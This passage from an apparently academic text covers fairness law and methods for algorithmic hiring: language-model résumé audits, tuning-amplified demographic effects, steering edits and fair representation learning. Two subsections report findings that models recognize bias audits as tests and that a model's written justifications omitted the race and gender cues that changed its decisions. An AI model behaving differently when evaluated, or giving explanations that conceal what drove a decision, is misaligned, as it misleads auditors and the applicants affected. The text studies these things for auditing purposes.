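In the example with thresholds of −0.6 and 0.4, a man with an *f* of 0.1 is rejected, while a woman with the same *f* is selected. The copy identifies a group of people whose outcome depends on their inferred sex in this way. Lohaus and colleagues say that these people are likely to have gained or lost a favourable decision because of their inferred sex, but accept that they cannot be certain about any one person, because retraining the same network changes about 7% of decisions for reasons unrelated to sex, and a particular man's rejection might be one of those.

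This also weakens Bent's test of rerunning the program without the fairness constraint. Some plaintiffs would get a different answer even if the developer retrained the program with the constraint in place. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that the evidence has to come from a whole population, where a court can compare the number of changed decisions with the number that retraining alone would produce.

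A court may need less certainty than that, since under Title VII sex only has to be a motivating factor. If a man's *f* is near the middle of a wide band, most retrained networks would probably still reject him and select a woman with the same score. An expert could check by training the network many times and counting how often this happens. For someone at the edge of the band, or for anyone in the smiling task, the count would probably be too close to show anything.

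A woman can be rejected because *g* classifies her as a man and she is therefore held to the threshold for men, much as short-haired women lost jobs in Lipton and colleagues' experiment. She is disadvantaged by the network's inference about her sex rather than by her sex itself, and a comparison based on recorded sex would place her in the group that the correction favored.

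## Language models that decide about people

An employer can now screen résumés without training a classifier. The employer gives a large language model the job advertisement and the résumé as one text, and the model outputs "yes" or "no". The text may indicate the applicant's race or sex through a first name, a pronoun, a dialect or an explicit statement.

The definition of blindness assumes that the attribute *S* is a separate input from the other features *x*, but free text mixes the two. Researchers therefore change the words that signal race or sex, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and check whether the decision changes.

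### The paired-résumé audit

Economists developed this method to study human employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in callback rates.

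Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the later design to 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, with the two profiles in each pair identical except for the name. They gave each model one profile at a time and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They set the models to always give their most probable answer, so chance played little part.

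Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate advances, *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and *N* the total number of pairs. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*N*. For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names. Of the other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most of the later models favored women.

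The gap understates how often a name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favor of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Given its gap of 3.01 points, only the Black-named candidate advanced in about 2,180 of these pairs and only the white-named one in about 1,460. Race may not explain the difference in any particular pair, because a model may respond to a name's spelling or to the social class it suggests. If names had only arbitrary effects, the two counts would be roughly equal, so the difference between them is the evidence of racial treatment.

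The audit compares two applicants who are similarly situated in every respect on paper, a comparison courts rarely have. It tests for a direct effect with the rest of the résumé held fixed. It therefore misses a model that marks down graduates of women's colleges, because both candidates in a pair attended the same college. It also doesn't measure disparate impact, which depends on the people who actually apply. It can't show that a particular plaintiff lost a job because of race, but a plaintiff could still use it as evidence of how the employer's system treats similar people. Such evidence may soon matter in court, since a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the hiring software company Workday must face class-action claims, as Gao and colleagues note.

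### When the model recognizes the test

Language models often recognize an audit, whereas the human recruiters in the original experiments did not know that the résumés were invented. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. When a model had to rank four applications that differed only in names associated with different races, it always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases.

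The models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so these ties are weak evidence of a hidden preference. A tie is an obvious result for nearly identical applications, and it doesn't show how a model would rank ordinary applicants.

To disguise their test for racial bias, Vohra and Ravikiran had language models rank applications of different quality against each other. Each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position on the list. The models' output identified these as bias tests, unprompted, only 2% of the time. Across the disguised rankings, single ratings and yes-or-no decisions, none of 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, rates of positive decisions for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. The first candidate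 on the list gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one.

These results are good for the models but have limits. The rankings in lending and medical care were too imprecise to rule out a disparity as large as one reported in an earlier study. The prompts were also short and neutral, and other wording can produce bias against groups that have traditionally faced it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that job postings with "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered female candidates' scores, while coded exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group.

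### Stated race, sex and disability in 177 occupations

Testing for disparate treatment is simpler with explicit labels, because nobody has to guess what a name conveys. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) generated 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations. They made eight versions of every résumé, each with a block stating a different combination of sex (male or female), race (Black or white) and disability status (disabled or not). Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

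To separate the effect of the label from that of the qualifications, they fitted the model

log [ P(select *i*) / P(select *j*) ] = Σ β × (difference in stated attributes) + Σ δ × (difference in qualifications) + λ × (difference in position).

Each β measures how a label changes the odds when everything else is equal. Twenty of the models had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training on selected examples and human preferences to make a model follow instructions and behave acceptably. The other nine had only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The table gives the difference in selection rates between otherwise identical candidates, alongside results from earlier experiments on human employers.

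| Stated attribute | Pre-trained models | Instruction-tuned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, compared with male | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black, compared with white | +2% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled, compared with not disabled | −3% | −6% | −41% |

These percentages are ratios, so a 13% advantage means that the tuned models choose a woman about 53% of the time and a man with the same qualifications 47%. The comparison with people is also inexact, because human employers were deciding whether to reply to one application and did not see a standard block of demographic facts.

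Wang and colleagues also compared ten tuned models with their own pre-trained versions. Tuning increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. Because the two versions of each model share an architecture, this is strong evidence that the additional training caused the increases.

The pre-trained models chose almost at random, and tuning amplified the influence of qualifications as well as demographic traits. It increased the weight given to each qualification by 235% to 352%. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat faster than these weights, while the disability penalty grew more slowly. The tuned models therefore penalize disabled applicants more than the pre-trained models did, but give disability less weight relative to education or experience.

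The models' internal vectors changed in a similar way. Wang and colleagues changed one candidate's label in a pair of résumés, recorded how the vector changed at each layer, and measured how much of the change pointed toward choosing that candidate. They then subtracted the pre-trained model's result from the tuned model's. In the final layer of Olmo-3-32B, the difference was +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates. This measure is better evidence of what the model uses than a probe is, because it follows the direction that determines the answer. But at the final layer it is nearly the same as the answer, so its agreement with the model's behavior is not independent confirmation.

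Wang and colleagues suggest that the tuning data are the cause. Among 110,295 safety examples in Olmo-3's public data, 34% fewer advocated equality for disabled people than for gender, and 40% fewer than for race. This could explain why disabled candidates fare worst, but not why women gain more than Black candidates across the tuned models, since race had more such examples than gender. Testing the explanation properly would require training a model on a different mixture.

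### How realistic context brings the gaps back

An employer might try telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement that favoring any group is wrong. They used real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns. When the prompt included little other context, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

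The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, while keeping the instructions against bias in the prompt. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from about 2 percentage points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the settings, gaps reached 12 points, and the models consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size.

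Small changes to the prompt had hard-to-predict effects. The gap under Meta's description disappeared when the models had to write a short justification before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, but with short prompts, so their results don't show whether such context would still bring gaps back.

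The models' written reasons did not reveal the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés when only the demographic signals changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, explaining that government experience was transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly on the stated grounds that the experience was mostly in government and the military.

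A court that saw both explanations might infer pretext, but a real applicant receives only one. An employer who repeats that explanation in good faith would unknowingly be giving a false account of the decision.

### Editing race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal vectors instead of the prompt. Their edit works as follows at each layer.

1. Run the model on texts that signal one group and on texts that signal the other, and average the vectors for each. Call the averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.
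2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies (plus a tiny constant, so that the division never fails). Scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u* along which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups on that direction, *m* = (*r*₊·*u* + *r*₋·*u*)/2.
4. When the model reads a new résumé, replace every vector *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*.

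The last step moves every vector to the midpoint along *u* and leaves its other components unchanged. For example, if one group averages 2 on the race direction and the other averages 6, every vector's value on that direction becomes 4. The full edit subtracts one correction for race and another for sex. The researchers learned the directions from short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, so the résumés were a fair test of whether the method works on unfamiliar text.

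In four models with public weights, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case and typically to below 1. When résumés had no names, the models favored members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over members of similar groups from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though Karvonen and Marks had derived the race direction from names. This is good evidence that the models represent the racial clues in names and colleges partly in the same way.

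The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by less than half a point for two of the models but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It also raised that model's average acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but a rise of 13.5 points is too large for that. If a group trails by 11 points and makes up half the applicants, raising it to the other group's level increases the average by only 5.5 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size would add only another 5.5. The edit must also have changed how the model judged applicants more generally.

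### Differences that decisions do not show

A model's decisions can also look equal while its internal vectors differ by group. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. Yet the average difference between the model's vectors for the two groups grew through almost the whole network, then nearly vanished in the last layer. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced much smaller differences.

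To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the vectors of 32 approved applicants with white names. At the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Subtracting it from the vectors of denied applicants produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, approvals of applicants with Black names were the easiest to reverse, so the models do not share a simple association between Black names and credit risk.

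Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits of outputs are insufficient. The experiment shows that the model could respond to information about race if something amplified it, which is a reasonable concern for anyone planning to retrain the model. But it does not show that the ordinary model uses race much, because the vector was 40 times the usual difference and represents no real applicant. Swapping the names, which changed the racial signal within its normal range, had almost no effect on decisions.

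Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of competence rather than race in Gemma-2-2B. They took the model's average vector for sentences in which people describe themselves as experts and subtracted its average vector for sentences in which people describe themselves as beginners. Adding the resulting direction to the model's vectors raised its hiring rate on 111 résumés from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. Candidates' positions along this direction differed by race and gender, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly.

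The groups differ along a direction that demonstrably affects hiring, which is more worrying than a race probe with a high score. A small difference in an internal score may leave most yes-or-no answers unchanged and still matter to applicants near the borderline. With only 111 résumés, a real gap in hiring could also have gone undetected. However, the direction is an imperfect measure of competence. In Llama-3-8B, candidates the model rejected often scored higher on it than those it accepted.

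An auditor can also test a model by moving its vectors along a race direction while leaving the text unchanged. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, did this partly because tests on text can contradict each other. In one task, models decided from a single utterance whether to convict a defendant. The legal model Saul-7B convicted 14.7 percentage points less often when the prompt stated that the speaker was Black than when it stated that the speaker was white. When only dialect signaled race, it convicted speakers of African American Language 2.9 points more often. An audit that used only explicit statements of race would have missed the bias against the dialect.

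Moving Saul-7B's vectors toward the Black end of a race direction raised its conviction rate by an estimated 19.7 points when the direction came from examples of dialect, and by 4.6 points when it came from texts in which people wrote about their racial identity. The method found little bias in a university admissions task, which suggests that it does not find bias everywhere. But a direction learned from dialect may also represent formality or education, so an employer could fairly ask whether the auditor had changed race, formality or education.

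Different signals of race may also occupy different parts of a model. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied three models using medical notes that either stated a patient's race or only hinted at it through language or country of origin. Both kinds of signal activated many internal units, but the two sets of units only partly overlapped. When asked to guess race from the hints, Llama-3.1-8B labeled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Altering the units associated with explicit racial terms corrected most of these errors, while altering those associated with language and country worked less well. Because the task was to guess race, the study shows how models encode race rather than how they would use it in hiring.

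### What the results prove in law

Wang and colleagues' experiment directly demonstrates treatment disparity, because changing a candidate's demographic label while keeping the qualifications the same changes the chance of selection. The disparity favors women and Black candidates, but it still fits the definition, and Title VII protects men and white applicants too. Removing the penalty for disabled candidates would meet only part of an employer's duty under American law, which also requires reasonable accommodations for disabled workers.

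Disparate treatment in the legal sense is harder to establish because it requires intent. An employer that instructed its model to ignore race has good evidence that it did not want a racial preference, and the preference may have emerged in training without anyone choosing it. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the employer had seen an audit of its own system and kept using it unchanged. European law on direct discrimination, which does not require intent, fits these cases more easily. A claimant would still have to connect the model's general tendency to their own rejection, and a 53% to 47% split between equal candidates is weak evidence for any single claim.

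The internal edit may look like another hidden adjustment by race. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's score is *w*·*v* + *k*, where *w* is a list of weights and *k* a constant. After an edit for race, the score is

*w*·*v* + *k* − (*w*·*u*)(*v*·*u* − *m*).

This is the old score minus a term that depends on the applicant's inferred race, much like the adjustment in Lohaus and colleagues' two-headed network. But the same expression can be rearranged as

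(*w* − (*w*·*u*)*u*)·*v* + *k* + (*w*·*u*)*m*,

which is a single rule that gives the race direction no weight. The formula alone therefore cannot show whether the edit is a racial preference. Swapping the inferred group can. In the two-headed network the swap changes some decisions, whereas in the edited model, changing *v*·*u* changes nothing. The edit applies one rule to everyone and does not aim at any proportion of hires, which should make it easier to defend than group thresholds.

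A real language model is not a single weighted sum, and the remaining gaps of up to 2.5 points show that the edit does not remove every effect. It also leaves some information about race and sex in the model. Karvonen and Marks aimed to neutralize the influence of race and sex on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts, and a model that spreads racial clues over many units can still carry them in directions other than *u*. The edited model may make little use of the remaining information, but someone could train a new scoring rule on its vectors to use it.

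## What removing a protected attribute from a representation achieves

Karvonen and Marks reduced the influence of race and sex on a language model's decisions but left information about both in its vectors. Researchers in fair representation learning try to remove the information itself, so that no scoring rule later applied to the vectors can use it.

### A regulator and a vendor

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) set the aim that most later work adopted, which is to remove from a representation any information that identifies members of the protected group "while retaining as much other information as possible". In the paper's scenario, an impartial party, such as a regulator, converts each person's data into a representation, and a vendor builds a classifier that receives only the representation. If the representation reveals nothing about group membership,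 the classifier will select both groups at the same rate, whatever the vendor wants.

Their method describes each person by a set of probabilities, one for each of several "prototypes", which are points in the space of the original data. The closer a person's data are to a prototype, the higher its probability. Training moves the prototypes to make this sum as small as possible:

*a* × (difference between the groups) + *b* × (loss of other information) + *c* × (prediction error).

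The first term compares the groups' average probabilities for each prototype. The second measures the error in reconstructing the original data from the representation. The developer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*.

The full method also measures distance differently for each group. Zemel and colleagues explain that high grades in economics might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports predicts it in another. The vendor's classifier does not use the protected attribute, but the step that produces its input does, so two people with identical records can receive different vectors if they belong to different groups. The system as a whole therefore has treatment disparity.

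### Adversaries and distribution matching

Later methods mostly use neural networks. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe adversarial training, in which three networks learn together. An encoder turns the input into *Z*, a classifier predicts the outcome from *Z*, and an adversary tries to predict the protected attribute from *Z*. Training improves the adversary's guesses, but it adjusts the encoder to minimize

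(classifier's error) − λ × (adversary's error).

The encoder therefore learns to help the classifier and mislead the adversary. A larger λ puts more weight on misleading the adversary.

Distribution matching replaces the adversary with a direct measure of how far apart the groups' vectors are. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Matsui Smola and Smola define as

MMD = the largest value of E[*f*(*Z*) | *S* = A] − E[*f*(*Z*) | *S* = B],

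where *f* ranges over a large family of functions of limited size. If the family is rich enough, the discrepancy is zero only when *Z* has exactly the same distribution in both groups. The developer adds it to the training objective as a penalty.

### Linear concept erasure

Adversaries and penalties require someone to train the encoder. Linear concept erasure edits finished vectors, so an employer can apply it to a representation that another company made. *Null It Out* (2020) does this by repeated projection:

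1. Train a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the vectors.
2. Flatten the vectors along the direction the probe uses, so that this probe can no longer tell people apart.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.

One round of projection is usually not enough, because several directions can each reveal part of the attribute. But each round removes another dimension, which may also contain useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the remaining information less.

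*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the usual convex measures of error, replacing each person's linear score with their group's average score never increases the expected error. If the average vectors are equal, the average scores are too, so the best linear classifier does no better than a constant.

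The method equalizes the averages with

*r*(*z*) = *z* − *W*⁺*PW*(*z* − *m*),

where *m* is the average of all the vectors. The matrix *W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part correlated with the attribute, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from the original vector. Of all linear edits that equalize the averages, this one changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. When the researchers erased grammatical categories from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of repeated projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

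The guarantee that the protected attribute can't be recovered applies only to linear classifiers. Suppose everyone in group A has the value 0 in some direction, while half of group B has −1 and the other half has 1. Both groups average 0, but squaring the value identifies everyone's group. Equal average scores also don't ensure equal selection rates. If everyone in A scores 0.5 and B is split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 selects nobody from A and half of B.

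*LEACE* conjectures that it is infeasible to stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods remove more in tests but leave it unclear whether the attribute is gone or just harder to recover. It proposes a method with guarantees that depend on conditions about the whole population.

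### What complete removal would guarantee

Suppose a method worked perfectly. Parikh and colleagues distinguish two things this could mean. Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in both groups:

P(*Z* = *z* | *S* = A) = P(*Z* = *z* | *S* = B) for every *z*.

Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same true outcome:

P(*Z* = *z* | *Y* = *y*, *S* = A) = P(*Z* = *z* | *Y* = *y*, *S* = B) for every *z* and *y*.

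If *Z* is marginally invariant, any screener that uses only *Z* satisfies demographic parity. The screener selects everyone whose vector falls in some set, and both groups have the same share of people in that set, so their selection rates are equal. If *Z* is class-conditionally invariant, any such screener satisfies equalized odds, by the same argument applied separately to qualified and unqualified applicants.

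If base rates differ, a useful representation cannot have both properties. Under class-conditional invariance, each group's vectors are a mixture of the same two distributions, one for qualified people and one for unqualified people. With *p*(A) as its base rate, group A's mixture is

P(*z* | A) = *p*(A) × P(*z* | *Y* = 1) + (1 − *p*(A)) × P(*z* | *Y* = 0),

and group B's is the same with *p*(B). Marginal invariance makes the two mixtures equal, so subtracting one from the other gives

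0 = (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) × (P(*z* | *Y* = 1) − P(*z* | *Y* = 0)).

If the base rates differ between groups, qualified and unqualified people must have the same distribution of vectors, so the representation contains no information about who is qualified.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove an approximate version. For a yes-or-no decision,

(gap in selection rates) + (larger gap in error rates) ≥ |*p*(A) − *p*(B)| × (TPR − FPR),

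where the error-rate gaps are those in true and false positive rates. In the worked example the right side is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 0.21. The screener is exactly at this limit, since its selection rates differ by 21 points and its error rates are equal. If the employer removed the selection gap without making the screener less informative, the true or false positive rates would have to differ by at least 21 points.

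Invariance also conflicts with calibration by group. Marginal invariance gives both groups the same average score, but calibrated scores must average 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B. Class-conditional invariance gives qualified people the same average score in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people. By Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, such scores can be calibrated only if they predict perfectly.

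### The error floor

Demographic parity also forces a screener to make mistakes when base rates differ. Let *e*(A) and *e*(B) be the shares of each group that it classifies wrongly, and let *q* be the selection rate the groups share. In group A,

*q* − *p*(A) = (share wrongly selected) − (share wrongly rejected).

The error rate *e*(A) is the sum of these two shares, so it is at least as large as the difference between *q* and *p*(A). The same is true of B. Adding the two results gives

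*e*(A) + *e*(B) ≥ |*q* − *p*(A)| + |*q* − *p*(B)| ≥ |*p*(A) − *p*(B)|.

If a screener selects both groups at the same rate, and their base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.3. With 100 applicants in each group, that is at least 30 mistakes, however good the data. The original screener makes 29, so no such screener can match its accuracy.

The employer can choose who bears the mistakes. If it selects 45% of each group for interviews, it must reject at least 15 qualified people from A and select at least 15 unqualified people from B. If it selects 60% of each group, it can avoid mistakes in A but must select at least 30 unqualified people from B. If it selects 30%, it must reject at least half of A's qualified applicants.

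A screener that only narrows the gap in selection rates has a lower floor, equal to the difference in base rates minus the gap that remains. Parikh and colleagues checked 2,040 evaluations of their models against this floor, and none fell below it.

The floor is the minimum number of mistakes relative to the recorded labels. In the earlier example of biased labels, 40 of B's applicants were qualified, but managers had recognized only 30. Relative to the applicants' actual qualifications, the floor would be 20 mistakes, and 10 of the apparent mistakes could be corrections of the managers' judgments. The floor is therefore a weak objection to demographic parity when the labels are unreliable.

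### What happened in 1,860 training runs

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance in 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets and 60 on chest X-rays. On the tabular data they used fair normalizing flows, a method that models how each group's data are distributed and then aligns the groups. They also varied the base rates by discarding cases. The table gives results after they discarded half the positive cases in the group with the lower base rate, which widened the gap in base rates between the groups.

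| Data | Method | AUROC for the outcome | Selection-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | No removal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult (income) | Marginal | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult (income) | Class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | No removal | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Marginal | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
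| X-rays (edema) | No removal | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| X-rays (edema) | Marginal | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| X-rays (edema) | Class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the Adult and Dutch data, marginal invariance almost eliminated the gap in selection rates between groups, but it made their error rates less equal and predictions much worse. Class-conditional invariance reduced accuracy only slightly and made error rates more equal, but it left a larger gap in selection rates than marginal invariance did. Both methods widened the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions that were correct. In the Adult data, this gap rose from 0.18 to 0.49 with marginal invariance and to 0.40 with class-conditional invariance.

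Class-conditional invariance failed on one dataset, about crime in American communities, where it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28. Parikh and colleagues note that one of the groups it had to align had fewer than 80 records.

The X-ray results are more favorable to marginal invariance, which halved the equalized-odds gap for edema (fluid in the lungs). It also narrowed the gap for an enlarged heart and in the COMPAS data. This is consistent with the theory. Demographic parity forces a gap in error rates that depends on the difference in base rates, but removal can still reduce the original model's gap if that gap is larger. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removal because their methods had not removed all the information. Their own methods also left some in, since probes still recovered sex from the aligned X-ray representations with an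 AUROC of about 0.6.

They conclude that invariance is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. The evidence supports this for marginal invariance when base rates differ widely, but the experiments created some of the widest differences artificially. The X-ray results suggest that reducing unnecessary encoding of the protected attribute can make error rates more equal with little loss of performance.

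The two guarantees also differ in how well they hold when the population changes. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. The features of people with the same group and outcome did not change. The selection-rate gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal invariance, while the equalized-odds gap went from 0.05 to 0.03 with class-conditional invariance. A vendor that demonstrates equal selection rates on one employer's applicants therefore cannot promise another employer the same result.

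### Similar people with different vectors

Aligning two groups can require an encoder to treat similar people differently. Parikh and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that is more severe in one group. Suppose the sick patients in group A have severities of 2, 3 and 4, and those in group B have severities of 4, 5 and 6. Class-conditional invariance requires both sets of patients to have the same three vectors. If the encoder keeps each group in order of severity, a patient with severity 4 gets the highest vector in A and the lowest in B. The highest vector then represents severity 4 in A and severity 6 in B, and a doctor who sees only the vector cannot tell which severity the patient has.

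This closely resembles treatment disparity, because the vector depends on the patient's group as well as on the disease. Parikh and colleagues similarly criticize marginal invariance, which they say can require disparate treatment. An encoder can avoid disparate treatment by discarding severity altogether, but then the representation is less useful.

Race-norming, a banned practice, replaced each person's test score with their rank within their own racial group. An employer who used a representation that did the same to employment test scores would have difficulty distinguishing it from race-norming, even if the final scoring rule never received race.

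Linear erasure applies the same formula to everyone, which makes it look safer, but it can reproduce the hair-length problem. In Lipton and colleagues' artificial hiring data, women average 5 years of experience and a hair length of 17.5, and men average 11 years and 7.8. After linear erasure, every linear score must have the same average for both sexes. With only these two features, the only such scores are multiples of

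experience + 0.62 × hair length,

which averages about 15.8 for both sexes. A linear screener trained on the edited vectors must therefore reward long hair or ignore experience. A representation with hundreds of numbers offers more choices, but if its score rewards experience, it must still offset the men's advantage with something that women have more of.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) calculates the size of this offset. Suppose qualified people score *d* points more on average than unqualified people in each group. After linear erasure, the group with the lower base rate must then score |*p*(A) − *p*(B)| × *d* points more on average than the other group among people with the same outcome. In the worked example, qualified applicants from B would score 0.3*d* more on average than qualified applicants from A.

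Task-conditional LEACE, an alternative to ordinary LEACE, equalizes the groups' average vectors separately within each outcome and lets the overall averages differ. In a test on 19,237 chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under ordinary LEACE, and leaked about as much information about the tube. However, using it requires knowing the task and having its labels in advance.

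### Removal is often incomplete

Elazar and Goldberg showed that success during adversarial training can be misleading. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the mood of an emoji or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary was trained to predict the author's race, sex or age. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time because the data were balanced.

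They then fixed the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56% accuracy for the emoji task and 63% for the mention task, sex with 59%, and age with 57%. Without adversarial training, the figures for race were 64% and 72%, and the figure for sex was 60%, so the training removed some information about race but very little about sex. A likely explanation is that the encoder is trained only against the current adversary, which is still learning, whereas a new classifier is trained on a fixed encoder. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed all the information. The race labels were inferred from dialect and location, so the race results measure how well the method hides dialect at least as much as how well it hides race.

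In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of eight methods on six datasets. They used software that automatically searches for the best classifier, rather than choosing a few probes, and fitted about 110,000 models. The protected attribute became nearly unpredictable at high settings of the methods that add randomness to the vectors or round them to a few values, but it often remained predictable at every setting of the other methods. One adversarial method made nearly equal decisions on the COMPAS data, yet the attribute was still recoverable from its representation.

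The paper explains this with a theorem. If a network gives each distinct input its own vector, *Z* contains exactly as much information about the attribute as the original data. The theorem doesn't apply to networks that use randomness or rounding, because they can give different people the same vector. It also doesn't fully explain the experimental results, since a layer that reduces the number of dimensions can merge different inputs too, and information that exists in principle may be impossible to extract from a realistic amount of data.

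Cerrato and colleagues argue that for a single decision, other methods can equalize outcomes at least as well as fair representations and are easier to understand. The special advantage of a fair representation is that its maker can give it to others to use in their own models. Incomplete removal matters most in this case, because the recipients can train stronger classifiers than the maker tried, and these might recover the protected attribute.

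Retraining a classifier on edited representations can bring back a gap between groups even when nobody is trying to recover the attribute. *LEACE* tested its method on short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. Erasing gender from the biographies' vectors reduced the typical gap between women's and men's true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This happened because the method had equalized the average vectors of all women and all men, but not those of women and men within a profession, such as nursing.

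A check that looks reasonable can miss this kind of leak. The erased X-ray vectors still distinguished patients with and without chest tubes among those with the same diagnosis. But when He and colleagues compared an attack on the vectors with a simple guess based on the diagnosis, the attack did worse, which would suggest that the vectors revealed nothing extra about the tubes. An auditor therefore has to test within outcome classes as well as across the whole population.

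### Removal as a guard against shortcuts

The best argument for removal is that a model may rely on a correlation that will not hold. In a known example, a network trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. It will then do well on patients who have already been treated and badly on those who still need a diagnosis. Hiding the tubes could force the network to use the appearance of the lung instead.

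Jones and Glocker prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) that removing group information from a representation cannot be both effective and harmless if the people the model is later used on resemble those in its training data. Removal is effective if it eliminates group information that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it keeps everything that helps to predict the outcome in later use. An ideally trained network encodes group information only when it helps with prediction, so if the population stays the same, removing that information discards something useful.

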